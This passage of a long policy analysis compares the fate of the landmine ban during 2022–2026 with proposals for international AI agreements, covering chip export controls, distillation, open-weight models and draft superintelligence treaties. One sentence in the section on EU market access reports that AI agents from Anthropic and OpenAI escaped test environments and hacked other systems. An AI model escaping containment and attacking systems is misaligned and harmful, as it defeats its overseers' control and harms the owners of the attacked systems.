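Suppose a government loses 3 by giving up mines and gains 2 by joining the treaty first. If it expects the rebels not to sign, it stays out, because joining would leave it 1 worse off. But if the rebels do sign, it loses 4 by staying out and only 3 by joining, so it joins. Rebels could therefore push a holdout into the treaty by signing.

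Sudan's government joined the treaty two years after the country's main rebel movement signed a pledge not to use mines, and Iraq's government also joined after armed groups there had signed. But the Sudanese movement had stopped using mines before it signed, and there are too few such cases to say much about causes. By 2009, three armed groups in India and six in Myanmar had signed, but neither government had joined the treaty.

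To estimate the effect on mine use, the researchers modeled together whether the government joined, whether the group signed and whether mines were used. This allows for hidden factors that affect all three, such as a government's expectation that it will never need mines.

| Effect on mine use (negative means less use) | Simple comparison | After modelling the choice to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Government joined: effect on the government | −0.65 (± 0.23) | −0.55 (± 0.44) |
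| Armed group signed: effect on the group | 0.04 (± 0.31) | −1.02 (± 0.47) |
| Each further state that ratified: effect on the government | −0.038 (± 0.010) | −0.039 (± 0.011) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors, a measure of uncertainty. After this correction, the estimated effect of joining on governments barely changed, but it lost statistical significance, mainly because its standard error nearly doubled. The researchers concluded that the effect had disappeared, but the data now fit anything from a large reduction in mine use to a small increase. The result is a good reason to distrust the simple comparison, but it doesn't show that the treaty failed to restrain its members.

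The last row, which matters more for holdouts, shows that governments used mines less as more states ratified, and this result held up after the correction. If the relationship is causal, each new member made mine use harder to justify everywhere, including in countries that had not joined. The pressure on holdouts would then have grown as more states joined the Ottawa Convention, as it did under the Montreal Protocol's trade clause, but more weakly.

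That reading has a serious problem. The number of ratifying states is the same for every country in any given year, and it only rose during the period, so any steady decline in mine use will look like an effect of ratification. Mine use may have declined because old stocks were wearing out or because armies were changing how they fought rebels. The model accounts for whether a conflict was active but not for how the two sides fought it. The estimate also combines members with non-members, so it does not show that outsiders in particular responded. A better test would use a measure that differs between countries, such as how many of a government's allies had joined.

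### The pledges by armed groups

Geneva Call's pledge bans the use, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Armed groups that sign it also agree to help with clearance and accept visits to check their compliance. By the end of 2014, 50 groups in ten countries had signed. Landmine Monitor counts at least 70 groups that have promised since 1997 to stop using mines, some in their own declarations. In 2007, for example, a coalition of 18 organisations in Kashmir announced a total ban there. No new group made such a promise in 2020 or early 2021, and armed groups in at least six countries were using improvised mines.

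Gleditsch and colleagues suggest that the pledge may have restrained the rebels who signed it because signing gave them a rare chance at international recognition, and because rebels may be especially vulnerable to monitoring. Neither reason applies well to the United States or China, which already have all the recognition they need and would not let a private organisation inspect their arsenals. The FARC rebels in Colombia never signed but began removing mines in 2015 as part of peace talks, so a settlement can achieve similar restraint without the pledge.

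### Other explanations for the restraint

Whether the holdouts had a military use for mines explains most of their record on using them. India and Pakistan laid mines when they expected to fight each other, and Russia and Myanmar laid them while fighting rebels. China and South Korea fought no land war. The United States fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but its troops mostly patrolled and pursued insurgents rather than defending a fixed front, so their own mines would have got in their way.

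Mines may also have been less useful than armies once believed, as India's troubles in 2002 suggest. That would help explain why governments were willing to scrap old ones, but not why India and Russia developed new models or why the Pentagon fought to keep its stock. A government that thought mines were worthless would have given up almost nothing by joining the treaty.

Substitutes reduced the need for mines but did not eliminate it. By 2014 the United States had spent more than $1 billion over two decades on possible replacements, but its military leaders were still looking for a "reliable and effective substitute". The campaign may have prompted some of that spending, since a country that saw nothing wrong with mines would have had less reason to look for alternatives.

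The treaty could also have restrained the United States through its alliances, without any stigma. Treaty members are forbidden to assist with mines, so an American commander in Afghanistan might have avoided them to keep joint operations with allies manageable. This would fit the contrast with Russia, but the two countries also fought different kinds of war, and no published decision shows that allied objections were decisive.

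None of these explanations accounts well for the halt in exports. There were many wars elsewhere and presumably many buyers, yet Landmine Monitor has never conclusively documented one state selling or giving antipersonnel mines to another since it began reporting in 1999. It credits the ban movement and the stigma the treaty created. The halt began before the treaty, but the treaty may have helped it last. Russia's moratorium formally expired in 2002, and in 2009 officials said they were still observing it.

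Treaty members stopped buying mines and could also make it awkward to sell them to others. In June 2018 a private Indian company advertised an antipersonnel mine at an arms fair in Paris, and the organisers closed its stand on the second day. The clearest breach of the export halt came in Libya, where United Nations investigators found that Russian military contractors had brought in antipersonnel mines for their own use. Because the contractors were private, Russia could supply mines for the war without officially exporting any.

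## 2022–2026: Landmine use in Ukraine, withdrawals and the United States reversal

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave European armies a use for antipersonnel mines that most had not had for decades. Two large armies faced each other across a long front, and each wanted to slow the other's infantry. The war tested whether stigma against mines, if it had restrained governments before, would still restrain them when mines looked useful.

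### Russia and Ukraine

Russia never joined the Ottawa Convention, so the treaty does not forbid it to use mines. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article from Global Rift, quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that Russia has used mines "extensively" since 2014 and that their mass use since 2022 has given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage". Ukraine has an interest in saying so, but Landmine Monitor (2025) also found extensive use by Russia, and its 2026 edition again lists Russia as a user and an apparent producer.

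By February 2026 Ukrainian authorities counted about 132,000 square kilometres of possibly contaminated land, more than a fifth of the country. That figure covers unexploded shells as well as mines, so it is a poor measure of Russian mine-laying.

Ukraine, a member of the treaty, has also used antipersonnel mines, laying tens of thousands to slow the Russian advance, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, a reprint of a Washington Post article. Mine Action Review called Ukraine's conduct a "grave" breach of the treaty, according to ReliefWeb's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025).

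Ukraine could not legally leave the treaty quickly. Article 20 lets a member withdraw if it explains its reasons and gives six months' notice. But if the country is at war when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. The clause is meant to stop a government from leaving when it most wants to use mines.

In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for this. When members met in Geneva that December, Ukraine stayed away, and the others declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). They asked Ukraine to keep working with them but did not penalise it.

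Ukraine's notice suggests that its government wanted a legal justification for using mines. The notice is not evidence that the treaty limited what Ukraine did, since the United States had announced eight months earlier that it would supply Ukraine with mines.

### Five members leave

In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the treaty. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. All five governments gave formal notice of withdrawal between 27 June and 20 August. The plans in the table come from FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by an American Quaker lobby group.

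| Country | Withdrawal took effect | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | December 2025 | Acquire a stockpile |
| Latvia | December 2025 | Acquire a stockpile |
| Lithuania | December 2025 | Acquire a stockpile and start production |
| Finland | January 2026 | Start production |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | Start production; may need a million mines for its borders with Russia and Belarus |

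The five cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Their locations support this explanation. Of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia, all but Norway have left the treaty, and no member far from Russia has withdrawn. If states had generally lost faith in the ban, the withdrawals would probably have been more scattered.

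Russia's conduct drove members out of the treaty, whose organisers had hoped that members would gradually draw in the states outside. The main cause seems to have been Russia's invasion of a neighbour, more than its use of mines. A Russian minefield is no danger to Finland unless Finnish troops try to cross it, but Finland wants mines in case Russian troops cross the border. The withdrawals therefore weren't reciprocity in the strict sense. A state outside a ban can undermine it simply by becoming more threatening, because the threat makes the banned weapon more valuable to its neighbours.

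Russia's mines may still have had some influence, because its minefields helped stall Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive and other armies in the region could see how well they worked.

The withdrawal clause may also have led the five governments to leave sooner. Ukraine's situation showed that the clause holds members in the treaty once a war has begun, so a country that wants to leave has to do so at least six months before one starts. A government that thinks an invasion is possible but unlikely therefore has a reason to withdraw now, even if it would have preferred to wait.

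American policy could also have made leaving easier. Four months before the joint recommendation, President Joe Biden's administration announced that it would send mines to Ukraine, so a government planning to withdraw could expect less criticism from Washington. There is little evidence that this influenced the five governments much. The later American decision, in December 2025, cannot have influenced them, because all five had already given notice.

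### From near-alignment to transfers

In June 2022, four months into the war, the Biden administration had instead promised not to develop, make, buy or export antipersonnel mines, and not to use them outside the Korean Peninsula. It also promised to destroy any mines not needed to defend South Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) describes the policy as aligning American use outside Korea with the treaty's main provisions.

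An American official said Korea remained an exception because the treaty forbids members to assist anyone with mines. South Korea owns the minefields in the Demilitarized Zone, so joining the treaty would have kept the United States from meeting its defence commitments there. The same rule made it awkward for the United States to use mines alongside allies that had joined, but it also gave the United States a reason to stay out as long as it had an ally outside the treaty.

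Senior members of four congressional committees wrote to the administration that September with doubts about the new policy and asked whether it would give Russia, China or North Korea any incentive to join the treaty. None of the three has joined since.

On 20 November 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the United States would send Ukraine self-deactivating antipersonnel mines. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said Ukraine needed them because Russia was now sending soldiers forward on foot to prepare the way for armoured vehicles. The mines were part of a $275 million aid package, according to The Moscow Times' *US Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy* (2024). The Pentagon announced a second transfer on 2 December.

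The administration called this a "limited exception". The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* points out that the 2022 policy allowed transfers only for mine detection, clearance or destruction. The policy also ruled out helping anyone outside Korea do what the treaty prohibits. Ukraine was a treaty member, so the United States was now helping a member break its obligations.

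The transfers also ended the American export halt of 1992, part of a wider halt that had been some of the better evidence for stigma. The American halt had lasted through many wars, but few of them involved a close American partner that badly needed mines to hold off a much larger army. When Ukraine came to need them, the United States dropped the policy within three years.

### The memo of 2 December 2025

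Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo reversing Biden's landmine policy while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva. It became public only when the Washington Post reported it on 19 December. President Donald Trump had already rescinded Biden's directive. The memo from the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War (2025), ordered a review within 90 days and set an interim policy.

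| Subject | Biden policy, June 2022 | Interim policy, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Only on the Korean Peninsula | Anywhere, in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances |
| Who decides | Not left to commanders outside Korea | Regional military commanders, who then inform the secretary |
| Production and purchase | None | Allowed for mines that destroy and deactivate themselves |
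| Transfers | Only for clearance work or destruction | Only as American law allows |
| Stockpile | Destroy what Korea's defence does not require | Destroy only mines that are unsafe or do not work |

The interim policy largely restores the one Trump adopted in 2020. It still bans "persistent" mines, which stay active indefinitely, except for a small number used in training. Every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. These requirements are in some respects stricter than the 1996 rules in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

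Hegseth justified the policy on military grounds, writing that mines stop enemy troops from outflanking a unit, channel them towards places where American fire can concentrate, and reduce the soldiers and ammunition needed. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association replied that the United States faces no military threat against which mines would be useful on balance. Former senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote the original export moratorium, said the policy "invites other nations to do the same".

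The case for these mines depends on whether they switch themselves off. The Heritage Foundation had cited Pentagon tests in which only about one in 10,000 failed to self-destruct. But according to FCNL, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that such mines failed in the Gulf War 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported. If the Pentagon's figure was one in 10,000, the real failure rate was about 1.5 percent, enough to leave hundreds of live mines when forces scatter tens of thousands. Mines that do self-destruct can still be frightening. A Ukrainian whose farm was hit by Russian scatterable mines described hearing them explode about every 50 minutes until three the next morning.

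The 90-day review was due to end in early March 2026. A month later, Human Rights Watch was still asking what American policy was in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026). No final policy appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the memo keeps the interim policy in force until the secretary signs a replacement. The interim policy allows new production, but there is no public sign that any has started.

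Some members of Congress have tried to bring back the old limits. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Carson, 2026), from a House member from Indiana, proposed restoring them with two exceptions, one for Korea and one for support to Ukraine. In 1997 the treaty's supporters had refused an exception for Korea because they expected other exceptions to follow.

### Mines in Iran

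In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, images appeared online of mines on the outskirts of Shiraz. Four munitions experts identified them for the Washington Post as American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines (story also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces*, 2026). The United States is the only country in the war known to have the system that scatters them, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines...*. American commanders declined to comment. Iranian state television said the mines had killed several people.

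The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) notes that some of the mines lay near a missile base that American forces had already bombed, so their purpose may have been to keep missile launchers from moving.

The Ottawa Convention doesn't ban anti-tank mines, but the system, called Gator, is designed to scatter antipersonnel mines along with them, much like the mixed systems the United States tried to exempt at Oslo in 1997. On 3 April Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth whether American forces had dropped both kinds. The published images show only anti-tank mines, and the Associated Press account of Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition does not list the United States among the governments that used antipersonnel mines.

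If American forces removed the antipersonnel mines or chose bombs without them, that would be a striking case of restraint in a war the United States was fighting. But they may have had a practical reason, since antipersonnel mines do little to stop a missile launcher. Or they may have dropped antipersonnel mines that nobody has found or photographed.

### What the 2026 count shows

The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, published on 24 November, lists 162 members of the treaty, down from 166 a year earlier. Lebanon joined, and the five European states left. Using the same total for the world's states, 35 are outside the treaty, four more than in 2025.

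More governments are using mines than before the war. The 2021 edition confirmed new use by only one government, Myanmar's. The 2026 edition found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in 12 countries. There was also evidence of new mines on the Thai-Cambodian border, but researchers could not confirm who had laid them.

Production is harder to track because many governments keep the right to make mines without doing so. The 2025 edition listed 12 producers, but only four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) were actively making or developing mines. If the United States, Finland, Lithuania and Poland were all added, the list would grow to 16.

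Mines and other explosives left over from fighting killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died, according to *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. About 84 percent of the casualties were civilians. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that casualties rose 10 percent from 2024.

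Human Rights Watch says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the toll, but they probably explain little of the increase of 650 casualties from 6,279. Syria's casualties rose by more than half, or at least 534, to 1,602 after the fall of the Assad government let people return to land that was already contaminated. In Myanmar, which had the most casualties of any country (1,891), new mine-laying is clearly a large part of the cause.

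Funding for mine clearance has also fallen during the war. The United States, long the largest donor, froze its funding for the whole sector in 2025, according to UN News (2025).

### Did the norm hold?

One reading of these years is that the stigma was weak and lasted only while states had little need for mines. The most relevant governments are those that acquired a strong reason to want mines, and most of them acted on it. Russia laid mines, Ukraine laid them despite its treaty obligations, and five of the six NATO members bordering Russia left the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States supplied mines to Ukraine, a partner that needed them. Most of the treaty's 162 remaining members have had no comparable reason to want mines, so their restraint is weak evidence of the norm's strength.

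Official language has changed too. In his memo, Hegseth comes close to defending antipersonnel mines as ordinary weapons, which none of the six most powerful holdouts did before 2022. He calls mines a "force multiplier", treats them as one of several ways to control ground, and never mentions the Ottawa Convention. Price and Bower both hold that the campaign permanently shifted the burden of proof onto governments that wanted mines, and the memo weakens that view.

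The other reading is that the stigma still influences states but a serious military threat can outweigh it. Hegseth did not claim a right to use every kind of mine, and spent much of the memo explaining how the permitted ones would spare civilians. Biden's officials called their transfers an exception. These explanations are weaker evidence of stigma than they may seem, because the CCW rules already require precautions for civilians, and the withdrawal clause requires a member that leaves to give its reasons.

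In Geneva, other members expressed "regret" at the withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. Expressions of regret put little pressure on a government, though, and some delegations openly sympathised with the security concerns of the five departing states. Those states faced nothing like the loss of trade that the Montreal Protocol imposed on outsiders.

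The way the five left is better evidence that the treaty had mattered. They gave notice and waited six months, and none of them is among the governments that the 2026 edition reports using mines. A government that thought the treaty meant nothing could have stayed in and quietly ignored it. Their withdrawals suggest that membership had kept them from preparing to use mines, and that they were no longer willing to accept this. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was deeper for these members than their years of easy compliance had suggested, and it broke down when complying became more burdensome.

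Two other cases offer weak evidence that some restraint remains. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, and researchers reported no new mine-laying by either government, unlike in 2001 and 2002. But that conflict lasted four days and involved mostly missiles, aircraft and drones, so neither army had much time or reason to lay minefields. Lebanon joined the treaty even though it had recently been at war and borders two non-members, Israel and Syria. However, its army has never relied on mines to hold off Israel, and with so much contaminated land, the country has a good deal to gain from the clearance help that members can request.

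## 2022–2026: Trade restrictions, market access and shared benefits in AI

The five states that left the landmine ban lost no trade by leaving. But under some proposals for an AI agreement, members would refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders and might also refuse to buy their AI products. No AI treaty has such a rule yet. The closest existing measures are the export controls that the United States has used since October 2022 to try to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

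Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he called the Montreal Protocol an interesting precedent but warned his audience not to conclude that an AI treaty would be routine. He had good reason to be cautious. *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* explains that ozone was easier to deal with than climate change because the treaty covered specific chemicals, few companies used them, and safer replacements were available. The trade clause also depended on markets that outsiders needed.

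### A few companies make the chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that perform many calculations at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, mostly with a process that probably only two or three plants support. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory the chips need.

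Imported AI chips are harder to replace than the CFCs restricted by the ozone treaty. A country that could not import CFCs could learn to make them, and China had largely replaced its imports by 1997. To replace imported AI chips, a country would have to master several of the most difficult manufacturing processes in the world. China is trying, and already makes some notable AI chips. Refusing to sell chips to countries outside an agreement will therefore probably become less effective over time, and it also gives those countries a reason to make their own.

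### What export controls have done

The American chip controls are only a partial test of the Montreal mechanism. The protocol's trade clause let states outside the treaty keep trading if they met its limits, but a Chinese company cannot gain exemption from the American controls by accepting safety rules. The controls can therefore provide evidence on whether a lack of chips slows a developer down, but not on whether the promise of chips would persuade its government to join an AI treaty.

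The controls have also been unstable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Another rule, in effect since 15 January 2026, made it easier to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials now consider those sales case by case instead of refusing them by default.

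By the end of May there was concern that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) traces this opening to the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department responded with guidance that companies headquartered in China had needed licences since 2023, wherever they operated. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance let "bona fide" data centres keep using the chips they already had.

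A Chinese developer can also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from getting round the controls this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

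"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, counted across a data centre or a group of linked ones. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 15,824 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, the most that their draft treaty would allow for training a model. At the same rate, 760 would take about 15 days. A Chinese developer could therefore stay within the American limit and still train a model that the draft treaty would ban. It could also rent from several unlinked data centres, though training one model across them would be harder.

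The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect, but Chinese developers seem to expect one. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. If that estimate is right, a shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back, and foreign data centres have been easing it.

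### Capability can spread without chips

An outsider can gain from members' chips without using them, for example through distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

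It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Either way, a treaty that cut off chips but let outsiders query members' best models would have a serious weakness. Members would also have to restrict access to the models' outputs, and customers can conceal who they are by using accounts in other countries.

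Open-weight models are an even easier route, since anyone can download them. The United States restricts where its chips go but lets its companies release the weights of models trained on them. The rule that tightened remote access to chips also formally removed an export-control category for model weights, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule. Twelve days after the rule took effect, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. Washington had considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

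CFCs were easier to control than AI models because factories had to make every tonne, and old stocks eventually ran out. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using models whose weights are already public, but their draft treaty would limit how much further training those models could be given.

Controlling chips also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below their proposed treaty's monitoring threshold. They would therefore restrict some AI research as well, which they admit is controversial. The ozone negotiators did not face this problem,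 because the amount of CFC a refrigerator needed did not fall by two-thirds each year.

### How far behind the outsiders are

Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind the best American models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, had been 130. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind, at 175 days.

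Other estimates are similar. Mozilla puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months, by both an index of general capability and the length of task a model can complete. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

Four years of controls have therefore not opened a wide gap between published American and Chinese models. The controls may still have worked, since Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead without them. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, where American companies may have a larger lead.

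The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed. If Moonshot took a year to release its next major model and no other open-weight developer released a stronger one in the meantime, the lag would reach about 430 days. The remote-access rule could have a large effect by lengthening the time between releases, even if each new Chinese model were nearly as good as its American rivals when it came out.

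If an AI agreement left China out, trade restrictions would have little time to work. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. States outside the ozone treaty had longer than that to reconsider, and could do only limited damage in the meantime.

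### Who would miss the members' markets

The European Union's AI Act already sets conditions for selling general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion, 3 percent of which would be about $2 billion.

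The first serious test may involve American companies. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

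That dispute points to a limit of market power. A company can change the version of a model it sells in Europe to meet a condition of sale, or keep the model out of Europe, and still develop a more dangerous one at home. The Act also regulates companies' products rather than their governments' policies, so it gives the United States and China little direct reason to join a treaty.

A ban on outsiders' AI could also be costly for members. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the House of Representatives reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. But they proposed barring the models only from federal contract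 work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Members of the ozone treaty made a similar choice when they enforced the inexpensive bans but dropped the expensive one.

The Chinese developers might lose less from a ban than their American users would. When a company runs a free model on its own machines, the developer may earn nothing, so it would lose no sales under a ban. American companies also earn money by running open models for others. One of them, Fireworks, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by August, about twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March.

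Exclusion would affect possible holdouts very differently.

| Holdout | What members could withhold | What it would still have |
|---|---|---|
| A middle-sized state without a chip industry | Nearly all advanced chips, rented computing power and most foreign customers | Open-weight models that are already public |
| China | Nvidia's chips, ASML's machines, rented computing power and foreign customers | Its own chips and models, and a very large home market |
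| United States | ASML's machines, TSMC's production and customers in member states | Nvidia's designs, most of the leading models, and the chips already in its data centres |

Trade restrictions would work best on the first kind of state, which is like South Korea in 1992 but depends even more on imports. China's position resembles its position in the ozone talks, when a large home market and its own factories let it hold out for payment. The United States would be the hardest to influence. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory do great damage to its AI industry by refusing to supply it, but both rely on American military protection, and Taiwan in particular would be taking an enormous risk.

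### Two plans for dealing with non-parties

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the proposal closest to the Montreal trade clause. An International AI Organization would certify states whose regulation of civilian AI met agreed standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states chips and other inputs. A shorter version, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and that their trade policies would then give others a reason to join.

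In the strictest version, a state must enforce these bans to keep its own certification. This addresses a weakness in the Montreal clause, under which each member could gain by quietly continuing to trade. A government that did so under this plan would risk becoming an outsider itself. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse. In the earlier example of ten equal states, none wants to leave while all ten are inside, but if three leave anyway, each of the other seven does better by leaving too.

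The import ban would also be hard to apply. Members abandoned a similar clause on products made with CFCs but not containing them, because nobody could detect the chemicals' earlier use. Likewise, a finished car may show no sign of which AI model helped design it. Certifying whole countries makes the ban easier to apply, since customs officers need to know only where the car came from. But it doesn't help if a manufacturer in a certified country has downloaded a model from an uncertified one. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their plan also leaves out military AI, which may be what a holdout cares about most.

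The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much more severe. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, and only members could own large groups of AI chips or factories that make such chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders, and would need authorisation to sell them many ordinary chips. Outsiders could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor their use, but the commentary suggests members could end these rentals if necessary. Taiwan could take part without formally joining, much as it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

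If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would not have to take part, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others. The draft justifies force as self-defence, although many lawyers would dispute that a state may attack before an armed attack on it is imminent. None of the three older treaties authorises anything similar. A military threat might deter a small state, but would be far less credible against a holdout with nuclear weapons.

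Leaving would also be hard. A member would have to give a year's notice, then surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. The landmine ban required only six months' notice and an explanation. The stricter terms would deter a government tempted to leave, but they might also discourage it from joining. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to surrender its chips when it left.

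Another proposal, Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", is modelled on the NPT. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses it as an example of how an international body might inspect chips across many countries. The NPT promised states without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology, so the proposal also raises the question of what an AI agreement could offer in return.

### What members could offer instead

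Members could easily design an attractive offer for most countries. They could sell these countries chips, give them access to safe AI systems, and share the cost of supervising AI companies. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation could inspect companies for states that lack the staff. A country with no prospect of building a leading model would give up little in return. Many of the small states that joined the ozone treaty before 1990 made a similar bargain.

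Paying a state to give up frontier development would be much harder. The Multilateral Fund could estimate the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory, and it started with $240 million for three years. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was about 270 times that in 2026. Besides lost revenue, a government would be giving up whatever more advanced systems might have brought it, which nobody can reliably estimate.

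Chips or computing power offered as a benefit of joining could also be used to break the agreement. Chips supplied for medical research, for example, could train a forbidden model, whereas equipment for making refrigerators without CFCs did not help a factory break the ozone treaty. Scher and colleagues would therefore let members buy chips fairly freely for use in monitored data centres but would require American and Chinese consent for each sale of chipmaking machines. They worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

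A good enough substitute would reduce the payment needed. Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing AI models, and developers could get permission to train new ones for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Some evidence suggests this would satisfy many commercial users. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and the American companies using Chinese models have accepted being a few months behind the best. But the draft treaty might hold back general-purpose AI for decades, which is a much longer delay than those companies have accepted.

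For a government that wants an advantage over its rivals, narrower AI is a poor substitute for more general systems. A new refrigerant only had to keep food cold, which it could do whatever the neighbouring country used. A model that reads medical scans well may still do nothing to offset a rival's superior weapons or cyberattacks. Landmines posed a similar problem because armies could replace some of their uses, but no general wanted to be the only one without them.

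### The reward for staying out could be much larger

The most serious difference from ozone is how much an outsider might gain. A country that ignored the CFC limits could save money and perhaps sell more refrigerators, but one that kept developing AI after its rivals had stopped might gain a lasting economic and military lead over them. The more rivals had stopped, the more valuable that lead could be.

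This changes the tipping threshold in the ten-state example. With only a trade ban, a state gained *k* − 6.5 by joining, where *k* is the number of other states inside, so it joined once seven others had.

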